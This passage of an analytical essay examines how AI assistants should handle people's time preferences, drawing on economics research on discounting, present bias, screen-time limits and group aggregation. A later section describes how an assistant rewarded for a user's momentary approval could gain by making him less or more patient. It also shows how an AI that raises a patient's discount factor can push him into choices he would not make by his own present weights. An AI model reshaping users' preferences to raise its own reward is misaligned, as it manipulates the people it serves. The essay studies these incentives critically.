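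A defender of deference can also deny that there is any dictatorship. Sugden suggests that each self has its own area of responsibility. The woman decides this year what to do this year and will decide next year what to do then, and she can identify with both decisions. But this year's decisions include how much money to leave for next year, so the earlier self still controls how much the later one has available.

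### Impatience that is really about risk

Some of this dispute disappears once the assistant knows why a person discounts. Suppose a client has promised a freelance translator 100 pounds in a year. She has no pure time preference, but she would sell the promise for 90 pounds today because she thinks there is a 10% chance that he won't pay. An assistant that watches her sell such promises infers a yearly discount factor γ of 0.9. It then looks up how often such clients fail to pay and also finds 10%. If it applies both figures, it counts the risk twice and values the promise at 100 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 pounds. It would then sell the promise for 82 pounds, and she would lose 8 pounds by her own valuation.

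The error grows with the delay. If the chance of default is 10% each year, a promise of 100 pounds due in ten years is worth about 35 pounds to her, but the assistant values it at 12.

Ignoring the default records would avoid this mistake only while the risk stays the same. If the government owed her the money and was certain to pay, she would value the promise at 100 pounds, but an assistant with the copied γ would still value it at 90. The assistant therefore has to separate the risk from her time preference. If she would instead sell the client's promise for 85 pounds, dividing 0.85 by the 0.9 chance of payment gives a factor of 0.944, which is a pure time preference of about 6% a year.

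An assistant can make the same mistake with mortality. Suppose a man cares less about his nineties only because he may not live to see them. If his assistant copies his discounting and also uses a mortality table, it counts his risk of death twice and will advise him to save too little for old age.

A risk of unknown size can also make discounting hyperbolic, as in the model that Schultheis and colleagues used. *Hyperbolic discounting* (Said, 2018) applies the same reasoning to deals between people. Suppose half of the translator's clients always pay and the other half have a 20% chance of going bankrupt each year. The average promise loses 10% of its value in the first year but only about 2% in the eleventh.

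Her discounting then looks hyperbolic, but she won't reverse her preferences about a promise she already holds. If the client is still in business after ten years, she will discount the next year by 2%, as she planned. An assistant might lock her into plans for no reason if it mistook this pattern for temptation. If an assistant knew which clients were safe, it should stop discounting their promises altogether.

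The problem also affects an AI that takes its rate from financial markets. As Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain, people who expect humanity to die out next year have no reason to save, so there is less money to lend and interest rates rise. Expecting to be much richer has the same effect. An AI that discounted at the market rate and also allowed for the chance of a catastrophe would count some of that risk twice. *Estimating the Philanthropic Discount Rate* suggests that donors should probably give future beings no less moral value than present ones, but should discount for dangers such as extinction and the seizure of the donors' funds. People can reduce some of these dangers, which lowers the right rate.

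Separating the reasons also makes some corrections easier to accept. Suppose the translator believes her client has a 10% chance of defaulting, but his payment records show that it is 2%. An assistant that values his promise at 98 pounds is correcting her belief about him without changing how much she cares about next year. Even someone who thinks agents should always defer would expect a broker to speak up if the broker knew that a company was about to fail. The translator may know something about the client that the records don't show, so the assistant should tell her the 2% figure before acting on it.

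Lowering a discount rate can do harm if the high rate was offsetting another error. Quiggin (2007), in *Discounting the future, yet again*, says that rates of 8% or 10% work reasonably well for choosing public projects, but for the wrong reason. The people who propose the projects tend to overestimate the benefits, and a high rate offsets their optimism.

An individual may do something similar. Suppose a woman expects a project that costs 100 pounds to bring her 150 in five years, when it will really bring 120. At a discount rate of 10%, her forecast is worth 93 pounds today, so she rightly turns the project down. If her assistant lowers the rate to 5% but keeps her forecast, the project appears to be worth 118 pounds and goes ahead, although the 120 pounds she will actually get are worth only 94 at that rate.

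### Choices that affect other people

In most of these examples, the person who discounts the future also bears the consequences. Deference is harder to defend when someone else bears them. John Stuart Mill, whom Sugden quotes, thought that power could rightfully be used over a person against his will only to prevent harm to others. His principle therefore protects a man's decisions about his own pension, but not a decision to damage his neighbour's.

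People already seem to make decisions for others differently from decisions for themselves. Leora Urim Sung observes in *Time Bias and Altruism* that we often put off dental treatment even though it means more suffering in the long run, but that such biases typically disappear when we choose for others. *Temporal discounting*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that someone might use a lower discount rate for helping others than for himself, because he may not be alive in sixty years but other people probably will be.

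Suppose a landlord with a yearly γ of 0.8 asks his assistant whether to treat the damp in a flat. The treatment costs 1,000 pounds now and will prevent illness next year that his tenants would pay 1,200 pounds to avoid. If the assistant applies his γ to their benefit, it gets 960 pounds and advises against the work. But his γ doesn't measure how much the tenants mind being ill next year. If the law allows it, he may still refuse to pay because he cares more about his money than about his tenants, but the assistant should not present that choice as a calculation of what the treatment is worth to them.

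People who are not yet born can't object, hire another assistant or show a discount rate through their choices. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Against Discount Rates* (2008) is mainly about choices that affect other people's futures. He accepts discounting for inflation, other uses of the money and the chance of disaster, but rejects the idea that giving a poor family clean water in 2008 is in itself 5% more important than giving it to a similar family in 2009. He compares that idea to racial discrimination.

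Yudkowsky then calculates the effect of discounting over longer periods. If an outcome loses 5% of its importance with each year of delay, saving one person from torture today is worth the torture of 168 people a century later. At the same rate, saving the philosopher Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 would have been worth burning more than 1.2 billion people in 2008. Yudkowsky suspects that people find discounting acceptable only because they live at the date it favours most.

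Caplin and Leahy's work suggests an objection to the backward step. Someone who cares less about the future need not care more about the past, since he may discount both. But if he also discounted the past at 5% a year, Bruno's death would now matter less than a billionth as much as a similar death today, which is not much more attractive. The objection does not affect the forward calculation.

One reader replied that a 5% annual discount rate can't be absurd, because consumers accept such rates for themselves. That is a good answer for someone deciding when to spend her own money. But her willingness to pay 105 dollars next year for 100 now doesn't show that a stranger's thirst will matter less next year.

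Yudkowsky also criticises designers who would stop an AI's planning after a thousand years because their mathematics can't handle an infinite future. Such an AI would have no reason to avoid blowing up the galaxy in year 1,001. A short horizon adopted for safety has a similar danger, unless the people who approve the AI's actions take later harm into account.

#### Hanson's reply

The economist Robin Hanson answered Yudkowsky's post at length in *For Discount Rates* (2008). He imagines a billionaire who builds an asteroid deflector to protect every place on Earth equally. Rich, crowded cities offer to pay for extra protection. Poor, thinly populated places would rather have less protection and a share of the money saved. The billionaire agrees to both because everyone involved is better off, and ends up protecting some places much more than others without caring less about anyone.

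Hanson applies the same reasoning to benefits at different dates. A benefactor can protect people in the future directly, or can invest the money and let them spend it as they like. Suppose 100 pounds would buy a flood defence that saves people 300 pounds fifty years from now. Invested at 3% a year, the money would instead grow to about 438 pounds, which the people of that time would presumably prefer. Discounting at 3% also favours investing, since the 300 pounds saved is worth about 68 pounds today, less than the 100 pounds spent on the defence.

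This is discounting for other uses of the money, which Yudkowsky had already accepted, so the two posts conflict less than their titles suggest. They mainly disagree about people who do not care about the future. Hanson calculates that an investment earning 2% a year would grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰ in 12,000 years, even after allowing for a 99.9% chance that nobody will be there to receive it. He argues that if people cared about the distant future at all, they would be eager to invest for it, but hardly anyone is. He suspects that those who want policies for future people have a "paternalistic itch" to control the future instead of enriching it. An agent acting for a group should therefore not assume that the group cares much about the future.

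His calculation needs an economy that can grow by that factor, but the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Hanson himself mentions laws that hinder saving for the distant future, so a lack of such saving is poor evidence that nobody cares about it. The argument also works only if someone makes the investment. If a town spends the flood defence money on a festival instead, the people flooded fifty years later get neither the defence nor the 438 pounds. And money may not compensate for some losses, such as an early death.

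Hanson's argument is more convincing for gifts than for harms. If a family doesn't want to leave money to people in the year 2200, its assistant has no obvious right to give the money away. But a good agent does not help a client poison a river, even if the client doesn't care about the people downstream, and there is no clear reason to protect future people less than people downstream.

### Public discount rates as a precedent

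Governments have faced these questions for decades because they spend one generation's money on projects that serve the next. Their choice of discount rate can affect the result more than anything else in the calculation. A million dollars due in 100 years is worth about $370,000 now at 1% a year, but only about $7,600 at 5%.

*Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* describes two ways economists have justified a public discount rate. One bases the rate on what private investment would have earned if the government had not taken the money, which is Hanson's reasoning. The other defers to how citizens themselves trade present income for future income. The two give the same rate only under very special conditions. Philosophers and some economists prefer to derive the rate from ethical principles.

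In his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, Nicholas Stern chose his discount rate on ethical grounds. He set pure time preference at 0.1% a year, solely to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. With η = 1 and growth of 1.3%, Ramsey's formula gives a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus objected that the rate should match the returns people earn in markets, and used values close to 1.5% for pure time preference, 2 for η and 2% for growth, which give 5.5%. A million dollars of climate damage in 100 years is worth about 249,000 dollars today at Stern's rate and 4,700 at Nordhaus's, so Stern's rate makes a far stronger case for expensive action now.

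Pure time preference accounts for only part of the gap between Stern and Nordhaus. If Stern had set it at 1.5% and kept his other figures, his rate would have been 2.8% and the damage would have been worth about 63,000 dollars, a quarter of his original figure but still 13 times Nordhaus's. The rest of the gap comes from their assumptions about growth and about how much less an extra dollar is worth to richer people. Two designers who agree about pure time preference could likewise build AIs that give very different advice if their other assumptions differ.

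Economists are less divided than this dispute suggests. John Broome notes in *Discounting the Future* that many include a pure discount rate in their theories but few defend it. He adds that they often include it only for generality, since they can set it to zero. In a 2018 survey of about 200 experts by Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje, the median recommended long-term public discount rate was 2%. For pure time preference, the median was 0.5% and the most common answer was zero. These experts were advising on public policy, so their answers do not show that they would correct a friend who wanted to spend her own savings early.

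Some economists also object to a special low discount rate for people not yet born. *Rational Discounting for Regulatory Analysis* argues for discounting all of a policy's effects consistently, and that asking how much lower the rate should be for future generations assumes that it should be lower. A single rate does prevent officials from choosing the rate that favours their project. But if part of the rate reflects people's impatience about their own lives, applying that part to others is the same mistake the landlord made.

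Official discount rates have changed with politics. Sunstein and Rowell cite American guidance that set a rate of 7% in 1992 and recommended using both 3% and 7% in 2003. A million dollars due in 100 years is worth about 52,000 dollars now at 3%, and about 1,150 dollars at 7%. The Biden administration replaced these rates with a default of 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to restore the 2003 guidance. Britain cut its official rate in 2026 but left its figure for pure time preference unchanged.

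The British practice of publishing each part of the discount rate would suit AI systems too. Because the parts are published separately, a critic can accept the Treasury's growth forecast but reject its figure for impatience, and can vote against the government that uses it. A woman whose assistant plans her pension with an undisclosed discount factor γ can't tell whether it is allowing for the chance that she dies, for inflation or for its designer's view of how patient she is.

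## Which of a person's conflicting time preferences should count

At noon, a man asks his assistant to keep him off a video site that night. At 11 p.m., he asks it to let him use the site. Both requests express his preferences, so telling the assistant to adopt his preferences doesn't settle what it should do.

Suppose an hour of videos gives him 10 units of pleasure, and the resulting tiredness makes the next day worse by 12. He discounts quasi-hyperbolically with β = 0.7, and δ hardly matters over so short a time. At noon, the pleasure and the tiredness both lie ahead, so the hour is worth 0.7 × (10 − 12) = −1.4. At eleven that night, the pleasure is immediate and only the tiredness is multiplied by 0.7, so the hour is worth 10 − 8.4 = 1.6. He changes his mind whenever the tiredness makes the next day worse by between 10 and about 14.3 units. With a β of 0.95, the range would be only 10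 to about 10.5, so people with a slight present bias rarely change their minds this way.

### Dropping β

The simplest way to settle the conflict is to judge a person's welfare with β set to 1. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2003) do this in *Studying Optimal Paternalism*, which models taxes on unhealthy goods such as potato chips. They treat the extra weight on immediate gratification as an error and leave the person's other preferences alone. By this standard, the hour of videos is worth 10 − 12 = −2, and the assistant should keep the man off the site.

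One argument for this long-run view is that β changes his ranking only when the videos are immediately available. At any earlier time, he thinks the tiredness outweighs the pleasure. O'Donoghue and Rabin also say that economists "will and should be ignored" if they insist that becoming a heroin addict must be best for someone merely because he chose it.

A small present bias can also do a lot of damage, even to someone who knows he has it. Suppose a man can watch one free film on any of four nights. The films are worth 10, 13, 17 and 22 to him, in that order, but he discounts any film on a later night by 30%. On the third night he would take the 17, because the 22 is worth only 15.4 to him while it is a day away. If he foresees this, then on the second night he expects that waiting would get him the 17, which is worth 11.9 to him that night, so he would take the 13. By the same reasoning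 he takes the 10 on the first night. A naive man wrongly expects to hold out for the 22, so he waits twice and then takes the 17. O'Donoghue and Rabin find in *Doing It Now or Later* that when rewards are immediate, only sophisticated people, meaning those who foresee their own present bias, can suffer severe harm from a small one.

The main objection to the long-run view is that it assumes the man's preference at night is a mistake, when it is disputed whether impatience is an error at all. The view also doesn't depend on his request at noon, so an assistant following it would lock out a man who had never asked for a block and was happy to watch every night, if the videos tired him as much. And the assistant would need to know his β, which is hard to separate from δ.

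The long-run view can also conflict with what he wants at noon. Suppose setting up the block takes 1.5 units of effort. Without β, the block has a net value of 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he should set it up. At noon its net value to him is 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, so he puts it off. If he is naive, he plans to do it the next day but then puts it off again.

### What he would accept at both times

Another standard treats the man at noon, at night and the next morning as separate selves, and counts a change as acceptable only if it makes none of them worse off. For a single night, this means keeping whatever would have happened anyway. If the site is open, blocking it makes the night self worse off by 1.6. If the site is already blocked, opening it makes the noon self worse off by 1.4. The standard is attractive because it never sacrifices one self to another, but for the same reason it rarely supports any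 change.

It is more useful for judging a standing rule. If the site is blocked every night from tonight instead of left open, the man at eleven loses 1.6 from tonight's block but values each later night's block at 0.7 × 2 = 1.4. Two later nights are enough to put him 1.2 ahead. Every self therefore gains from the rule, except those on the last two nights it covers. However, at eleven each night he would still prefer the block to start the next night.

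Rasmusen (2012), in *Internalities and Paternalism*, considers a looser test, under which a change passes if the selves who gain from it could compensate those who lose. The rested morning self gains 12 and the night self gives up 10, so a block might pass even for one night. But the test can also justify banning a vice for exponential discounters, who don't change their minds as time passes, if they can't borrow as much as they would like.

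In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) base their standard on a person's choices instead of on selves. Roughly, they count one option as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. The man chooses to stay off the site at noon and to watch at night, so their standard ranks neither option above the other. They show that any standard that ranks more options than theirs must sometimes overrule a choice.

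Including the time of choice in the description of each option could remove the contradiction, but Bernheim and Rangel argue that it would make his choices useless as a guide. "Watching, chosen at noon" and "watching, chosen at night" would then be different options, so he could consistently want only one of them. But once the assistant decided for him, the option would become "watching, chosen by the assistant", which he has never accepted or rejected.

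Their rule is more helpful if there is an option in between. Suppose 20 minutes of videos would give him 6 units of pleasure and only 2 of tiredness. The values of the three options are then:

| | At noon | At eleven | With β dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No videos | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4 |
| An hour | −1.4 | 1.6 | −2 |

He prefers 20 minutes to the alternatives at both times, so the assistant can offer it without deciding which request counts. This works only because the first few minutes are the most enjoyable and the later ones the most tiring, and because he can stop when the time is up.

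Without a compromise like this, someone would have to decide which of his choices to ignore. Bernheim and Rangel describe an argument for following his noon choice, when he is far enough from the site to escape temptation, and one for following his night choice, when he may properly appreciate a pleasure he underrated at noon. They stay neutral because they think his choices alone can't settle the matter, but they say refinements of their rule can justify the long-run view.

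### His own view on reflection

The assistant could also ask the man which request he endorses on reflection. On a Saturday morning, he might say that he wants the block on work nights but not on Fridays. This answer comes from him rather than a designer, and it is more precise than either of his requests.

Economists often try to work out such answers without asking, by reconstructing what a person would have chosen if he had reasoned correctly. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object, as Sugden does in his own work, that this approach assumes an inner rational agent. In the video case, for example, the man may know at eleven exactly how tired he will be and still weigh the tiredness at 0.7. Correcting his reasoning would change his request only if we had already decided that β was a mistake.

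Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification without assuming an inner rational agent. He bases his account on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This answers part of the criticism, because attitudes can conflict even when nobody has made an error in reasoning. But the man could make his requests consistent by giving up either one, so requiring consistency doesn't determine which one the assistant should follow.

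Asking him directly avoids this guesswork, but a Saturday morning is not a neutral time to ask. No video is tempting him then, or at almost any other time he sets aside for reflection, so he will probably judge the coming week's nights much as he does at noon. If his feelings at eleven are evidence of what the hour is worth, the assistant should also ask him late in the evening, and on mornings both after he has watched and after he hasn't.

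### The latest instruction

An assistant that follows the latest instruction lets the man onto the site. It does not need a theory of what is good for him, and he can always overrule it. He may also know something at eleven that he did not know at noon, such as that a pipe is leaking and the site has a video on how to fix it.

If an AI always follows the latest instruction, people can't use it to hold themselves to a plan. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, a woman with health problems who asks her AI to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard this and help her order fast food. If the AI complies, her first request achieves nothing, and she would have done better to commit herself in some other way, such as locking her phone in a drawer.

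As a compromise, the assistant could always obey a request to lift the block, but only after 20 minutes. If the man treats a pleasure 20 minutes away as part of the future, β applies to both the pleasure and the tiredness. The hour is then worth −1.4 to him, as it was at noon, and he doesn't ask. He keeps the final say and can still get the plumbing video, though 20 minutes is a long wait if his floor is flooding. But if the present lasts an hour for him, he will still ask, and the delay will only annoy him.

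### Limits that people set on their own phones

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) describe a 2020 experiment that tested limits with delays like this. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram advertisements, and the participants installed an app that recorded their phone use. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, on which participants initially spent a combined average of 153 minutes a day.

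A random 60% of participants could set a daily time limit for each app, and any change to a limit took effect the next day. When time ran out, most could "snooze" the limit to get more time, either at once or after a delay of 2, 5 or 20 minutes, depending on their group. A fifth could not snooze. Participants could also opt out of the limits permanently, which about 4% did.

Nobody paid participants to set limits, but 89% set one that was strict enough to matter, and 78% still had one in the final weeks. Over twelve weeks, access to the limits reduced use of the six kinds of app by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. About half of that time went to other apps. If participants had kept strictly to their limits, they would have cut their original phone use by 53 minutes a day. Allcott and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to snoozing. Many people set a limit in advance and then overrode it,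 as the man with the video site did.

On average, participants gave up $4.20 to keep the limits for three more weeks, but about 42% would not give up anything. Participants without limits or payments underestimated their future use by only about 4%, which suggests that most of them were not very naive.

Allcott and colleagues also paid a random quarter of participants $2.50 for each hour by which they reduced their use over three weeks, and these participants cut it by 56 minutes a day. Their use was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes lower in the three weeks after that, which suggests that the apps are habit-forming. The researchers used a model based on both parts of the experiment to estimate that self-control problems cause 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. This is more than the 22 minutes saved by the limits because, in the model,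 overuse today strengthens the habit and increases use tomorrow. The estimate depends on assumptions about how habits fade and how use responds to financial incentives.

Participants also differed widely from the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a later brief on the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes of use a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% did not want to change how much they used their phones. An assistant that blocked everyone's apps at night would therefore impose a limit on many people who did not want one. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song also caution that the participants were volunteers who had help setting limits, and that short-video feeds have spread since 2020.

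The experiment provides good evidence that many people want limits and then override them, but it doesn't settle whether they are better off with the limits. People with access to the limits reported fewer signs of addiction and were more likely to think their phones improved their lives. Their overall well-being rose by only 0.04 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. If people's plans were a much better guide to their interests than their choices in the moment, we might expect a larger effect, although 22 minutes a day is a modest change.

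#### Learning from impulsive users

A video site usually records only what people do when they visit, so it may have no record of the man's request to be kept away. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares the site to a party host who sees that a guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

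In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a far-sighted "system 2" share control of the user. After each video, system 2 still wants another with probability q. System 1 continues with probability p, whether or not system 2 has had enough. Each video that system 2 wants is worth v on average, and watching any video means giving up something else worth W. If the user visits at all, the averages for his session are:

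videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the videos he wants and the second covers those he watches after he has had enough.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. He watches 5 videos on average, for a net benefit of 5. If the site improves its videos so that they hold his interest longer and q rises to 0.9, he watches 10 and the benefit rises to 10. If the site instead makes the videos harder to stop watching and p rises to 5/6, he also watches 10, but the benefit falls to zero. Viewing time doubles in both cases, so the site can't tell from session length whether it has helped him. If p rises any further, the benefit becomes negative and he stops visiting, so a site that keeps raising viewing time in this way would see steady growth until its users suddenly left.

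Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to tell the two cases apart. A site could survey people after a session, or check whether they visit less often as their sessions get longer. It could also insert breaks, because someone who leaves as soon as a break appears was probably watching on impulse. If someone asks an assistant at noon to keep them off the site, that is a similar clue, and the assistant can use it even if the site has no record of the request.

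The model is theoretical and can't show that the man's plan should prevail over his impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that they treat the long-run self's preferences as the person's actual ones. Someone who rejects that assumption can still accept their point that the same viewing time can go with very different opinions of the site.

### When the assistant can change his patience

So far the man's β has been fixed, but an assistant might be able to change it. Suppose it asks him at eleven to picture the next morning in detail, and his β briefly rises to 0.85. The hour is then worth 10 − 10.2 = −0.2 to him, and he withdraws his request.

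Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks*, study an AI that intervenes like this on simulated people. Their main example is a patient whose shoulder exercises are unpleasant now and help only later. At each step, the AI can temporarily raise the patient's discount factor γ, make the exercises less burdensome, or do nothing. They suggest that a real app might raise γ by guiding people to imagine future events as if they were happening now.

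Suppose each exercise session imposes a burden of 1 unit on the patient, full recovery is worth 20, giving up is worth nothing, and his γ is 0.6 per session. With four sessions to go, he values recovery at 20 × 0.6⁴ = 2.6 and puts the burden of the sessions at 2.2, so he continues. With five to go, the figures are 1.6 and 2.3, so he gives up. If the AI can raise his γ to 0.8, he will exercise with up to seven sessions left. Raising γ doesn't help with eight or more to go and is unnecessary with four or fewer, so if intervening has little downside, the AI should raise γ when five to seven sessions remain. Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best policy in their basic model always follows this three-stage pattern, although any of the stages may be empty.

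In simulations, an AI that assumed this simple model adapted to individuals faster than the alternatives when the model was correct. It still did better in 9 of 12 tests when the simulated people differed slightly from the model. It has not yet been tested on real patients.

Nofshin and colleagues say that such an AI should help only people who already have a long-term goal, and must not change that goal. These conditions may not be enough to protect the patient. With seven sessions left and a γ of 0.6, completing the course is worth 0.56 − 2.43 = −1.87 to him. He wants a healthy shoulder, but not enough to do seven more sessions, so an AI that gets him to finish makes him worse off by his own present weights. Because he discounts exponentially, he would have judged those sessions the same way in advance, so he has no earlier plan for the AI to help him keep. The man who asked at noon for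 help with the video site did have such a plan, but the model leaves out people like him, whose preferences reverse.

#### Which preferences should judge the change

Carroll and colleagues study the general question of how to judge an AI that can change what people want. In their model, a person has one of several possible reward functions, and the AI's actions can affect which one. In one example, an AI can turn a man, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now would never want to see conspiracy material, but after the change he would always want to. They compare eight standards for what the AI should do and find that each one either rewards influence that people might object to or is so cautious that the AI can often do nothing.

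Patience raises the same problem, because the assistant could gain by changing how patient the man is. If training rewards the assistant for how much he values its help at the time, it could get more reward by making him less patient, since letting him in at eleven is worth 1.6 to him when his β is 0.7 but 10 − 6 = 4 when it is 0.5. If the reward instead depends on how much he values the block at noon, the assistant could get more by making him more patient, since that value is 1.4 with a β of 0.7 and 1.8 with a β of 0.9.

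One-step training would not remove all of these incentives. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets a site more clicks now but loses its users' trust later. A system that optimized only for immediate results would choose clickbait, while one that optimized over a longer period might not.

Judging everything by the man's original preferences would not solve the problem either. The assistant might enforce a bedtime block long after he had moved to a job with late shifts. The assistant might even have a reason to change him. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he became one. An AI that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there even though he is unhappy.

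One standard that Carroll and colleagues propose allows a policy only if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. If we apply this test to discount factors, the shoulder patient's AI fails it with seven sessions left, because completing the course is worth 0.24 to him at a γ of 0.8 but −1.87 at his usual 0.6. With four sessions left, the course passes at both values, but he would complete it without help. The test therefore never lets the AI raise his γ when doing so would change whether he completes the course.

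It is less restrictive for the man with the video site, because he has conflicting wishes of his own. Suppose the assistant offers to remind him every night how he will feel in the morning, and the reminder always keeps him off the site. He would accept the offer at noon. He would also accept it at eleven at night if it covered at least two more nights, because by his usual weights he would lose 1.6 that night but gain 1.4 for each later night. The assistant could ask him at both times before starting the reminders.

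## Serving several people who discount differently

Two people who are each consistent over time can be inconsistent as a couple. Suppose an assistant manages the joint savings of a woman who discounts at 1% a year and a man who discounts at 10%, and gives them equal weight. With continuous compounding, a benefit one year away keeps 99.0% of its value for her and 90.5% for him. The average is 94.7%, which corresponds to a joint rate of 5.4% a year. A benefit a hundred years away keeps 36.8% of its value for her and almost none for him. The average is 18.4%, which corresponds to a joint rate of 1.7% a year.

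The joint rate falls because the man values distant benefits so little that changes in the average depend mostly on the woman's valuation. The couple's joint preferences can therefore reverse. On average they would rather have 104 pounds in 51 years than 100 pounds in 50. But if the assistant averages again after fifty years, the 104 pounds are a year away and worth only 98.5, so it takes the 100. This happens even though she has preferred to wait all along and he has always preferred the earlier payment.

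Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, prove that this happens with any weighted average of the preferences of people who value each moment alike but have different discount factors. If a population's factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average weight at delay t is exactly 1/(1 + t), the same hyperbola under which a man switched from 110 dollars to 100 in the first section. An analyst who averaged the choices of thousands of consistent people could therefore wrongly conclude that the typical person is present-biased.

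### Differences of taste and differences of opinion

Economists have used this kind of average to set public discount rates. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), Weitzman asked 2,160 economists what rate to use for projects to limit climate change. Their answers ranged from −3% to 27%. He averaged the discount factors instead of the rates, which gives a rate of 4% over one year, 3.3% over thirty, 2.4% over a hundred and 1.3% over four hundred. By 2014, Britain, France, Norway and Denmark recommended rates that fall as the horizon lengthens.

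Freeman and Groom (2014) argue in *Positively Gamma Discounting* that whether this average makes sense depends on why the economists disagreed. If they had different ethical views, surveying more of them only describes the disagreement better. Weitzman's method is then defensible, though a majority vote might favour the median rate instead. If they were forecasting future interest rates, their differences were errors, which partly cancel out as the number of forecasters grows. Even if the 2,160 answers contained only as much information as 12 independent forecasts, the rate over four hundred years would be 72% of the short-term rate, compared with 32% under Weitzman's method. Before averaging, the couple's assistant should likewise check whether the man's 10% reflects impatience or a fear that their pension fund will fail.

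Averaging also gives a patient minority a lot of influence over the distant future. In *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon*, Dong, Tol and Wang (2025) estimated the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon separately for each of 79,273 people in 76 countries, using that person's attitudes to time and risk. The average estimate was 30.5 dollars, 5.6 times the figure for a single person with average attitudes. The median was only about 7 dollars. The multiple of 5.6 is uncertain, because the survey asked about trade-offs over a single year and Dong and colleagues converted the answers into discount rates by matching them to a survey of economists. The multiple ranged from 2.7 to 195 in their alternative calculations.

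### Why a single group factor fails

Giving the group a single discount factor, such as the average of its members' factors, could avoid the reversals, but it can conflict with unanimity, the requirement that the group prefer a plan whenever all its members do. Jackson and Yariv give an example with one person who cares only about today (γ = 0) and another who does not discount at all (γ = 1). Suppose a plan gives each of them 10 units on each of three dates, and they could change it to 11, 4 and 16. The first person's total would rise from 10 to 11 and the second's from 30 to 31, so both want the change. A planner using the average factor of 0.5 would reject it, because at that factor the old plan is worth 17.5 and the new one 17.

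They prove that every compromise factor has this problem. A smooth group utility function that respects unanimity and is time-consistent must use one member's discount factor, and if all the members' factors differ, that member's preferences alone determine the group's choices.

Majority voting does not help either, because the majority's preferences can form a cycle. This happens if we add a third person with a γ of 0.5 and a third plan of 12, 4 and 13. The people with γ values of 0 and 1 prefer the second plan to the first, those with 0 and 0.5 prefer the third to the second, and those with 0.5 and 1 prefer the first to the third.

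Kenneth Arrow described a related theorem about policies that respond to the state of the world but ignore the date, and Milgrom (2024) completed the proof in *Kenneth Arrow's Last Theorem*. Suppose any state can follow any other and everyone has a different discount factor. If such a policy is efficient, meaning that no alternative would benefit someone without harming anyone else, it must be one person's favourite policy. This is because an efficient compromise has to favour patient people more and more as time passes, and a policy that ignores the date can't do that. The theorem matters for AI because standard reinforcement learning looks for policies that depend on the state but not the date.

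### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, shows what can happen to an agent that combines two aims. At each step it can work or play. Play brings a reward of 0.5 and has a γ of 0.5, because the agent cares much less about future play than about playing now. Work brings 0.3 and has a γ of 0.9. The two aims could equally belong to two people who share a household robot. The agent adds up the discounted rewards:

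| Plan | From play | From work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever, so the agent plays. At the next step it faces the same choice, so it plays again. It always intends to start work at the next step but never does, so it ends up with the plan worth 1.00, the worst of the four.

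Pitis proves that this problem is general by showing that a group's preferences can't meet all of the following conditions. The group must rank its options coherently, judge gambles by their expected value, and be time-consistent. It must be indifferent between two options whenever every member is. The rule for combining members' preferences must work for any set of preferences, and each member must be able to affect the result. The indifference condition is weaker than unanimity, since it would let a group count a sociopath's wishes as a reason against an option.

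A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under the conditions on gambles and indifference, the group's value for an option is a weighted sum of its members' values, with the same weights in every situation. If two futures start at the next step and differ only in the amount of play, the difference in their value tomorrow is multiplied by 0.5, the factor for play, when valued today. A time-consistent group must get the same result by applying its own factor, γ, to tomorrow's valuation, so γ must be 0.5. If the futures differ only in the amount of work, the same reasoning requires γ to be 0.9. The group can't have both factors, so the conditions can hold together only if all members discount alike.

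### Weights that depend on history

Pitis's solution is to let the weights change. After each step, the agent multiplies each party's weight by that party's own γ. If both weights start at 1, after one step they are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. At the first step, playing is worth 0.5 and working 0.3, so the agent plays. At the second step, playing is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and working 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the agent starts work and never stops. He proves that such weights satisfy all the conditions. The rewards are then non-Markovian, meaning they depend on the past as well as the present situation, but the agent only has to remember one number for each party.

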